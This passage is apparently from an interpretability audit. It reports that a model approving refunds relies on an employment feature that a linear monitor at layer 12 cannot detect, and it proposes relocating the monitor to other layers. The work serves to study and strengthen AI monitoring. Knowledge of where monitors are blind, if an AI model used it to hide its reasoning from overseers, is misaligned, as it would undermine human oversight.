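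A quadratic validation probe for employment outputs the new value after 94% of the swaps from employees' requests. Linear validation probes for the refund amount, the customer's tone and damage to the item change their outputs in at most 2% of cases, so the swap probably did not work by altering one of these other grounds for a refund.

The auditors can now conclude that, for requests like these, later layers use a stored record of employment that a linear probe at layer 12 cannot detect. The results don't show that the model is trying to conceal this record, or that employment matters only at layer 12. The auditors can move the linear monitor to the middle of layer 9 or the output of layer 13, where it would work on the current model. If the quadratic and MLP probes had also failed, the difference in approval rates would still have shown that the model used employment, but the auditors would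 have had to check other token positions or look for a code that neither probe could learn.
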